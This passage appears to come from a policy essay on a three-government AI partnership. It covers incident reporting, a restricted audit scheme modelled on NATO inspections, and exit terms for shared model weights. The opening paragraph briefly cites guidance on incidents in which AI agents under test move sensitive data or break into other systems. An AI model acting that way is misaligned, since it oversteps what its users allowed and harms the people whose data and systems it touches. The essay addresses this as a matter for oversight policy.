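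In October 2026 the NSA and other American agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which AI systems under test take significant actions that their users did not intend. Examples include agents that move sensitive data or break into other systems (NSA, 2026). The practices cover reporting, but they are advice to organisations and create no duty between governments. The partners could still use them as a common definition of what to report.

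Secrecy is the main obstacle to prompt warnings. B may know that an intruder copied A's files only because B's intelligence service has access to the intruder's computers, and promptly warning two other governments could endanger that access. The rule should therefore require B to say which of A's files are at risk but allow it to withhold how it found out. The reporting period should begin when B has reasonable grounds for suspicion. If it begins at confirmation, a nervous ministry can delay the warning for weeks by continuing to investigate.

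A right of audit would let A check that B deletes old recordings and restricts access to the weights. It is also the reform that governments will resist most, since a foreign inspector who can examine B's servers will learn a lot about B's defences. A partial precedent is NATO, whose security office inspects how member countries protect the alliance's classified information. A, B and C could use a similar system in which B's own auditors inspect the systems, an engineer from A chooses which records to sample, and B can hide unrelated files. A would learn less than from an unrestricted inspection, but much more than from an annual letter confirming compliance.

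Exit terms should say which weights a departing country keeps, who may still use its data, how much notice it must give and who pays to replace what it supplied. These matters can be awkward to settle. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 because it had bought a Russian air defence system, and years later the two governments were still arguing about the roughly $1.4 billion Turkey said it had already paid. A dispute over weights would be harder to settle than one over money, because nobody can prove that weights have been deleted.

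Good exit terms are hard to agree on, mainly because vague ones favour the strongest partner. C has more to fear from a sudden departure than A does, so A gains influence by leaving the terms vague. C's best chance to change this is before it hands over its recordings from the straits. It could ask for 12 months' notice, a permanent right to use the versions it already has, and release of the escrow deposit if A leaves early. A would probably want something in return, such as C's promise never to pass those versions to a fourth country.
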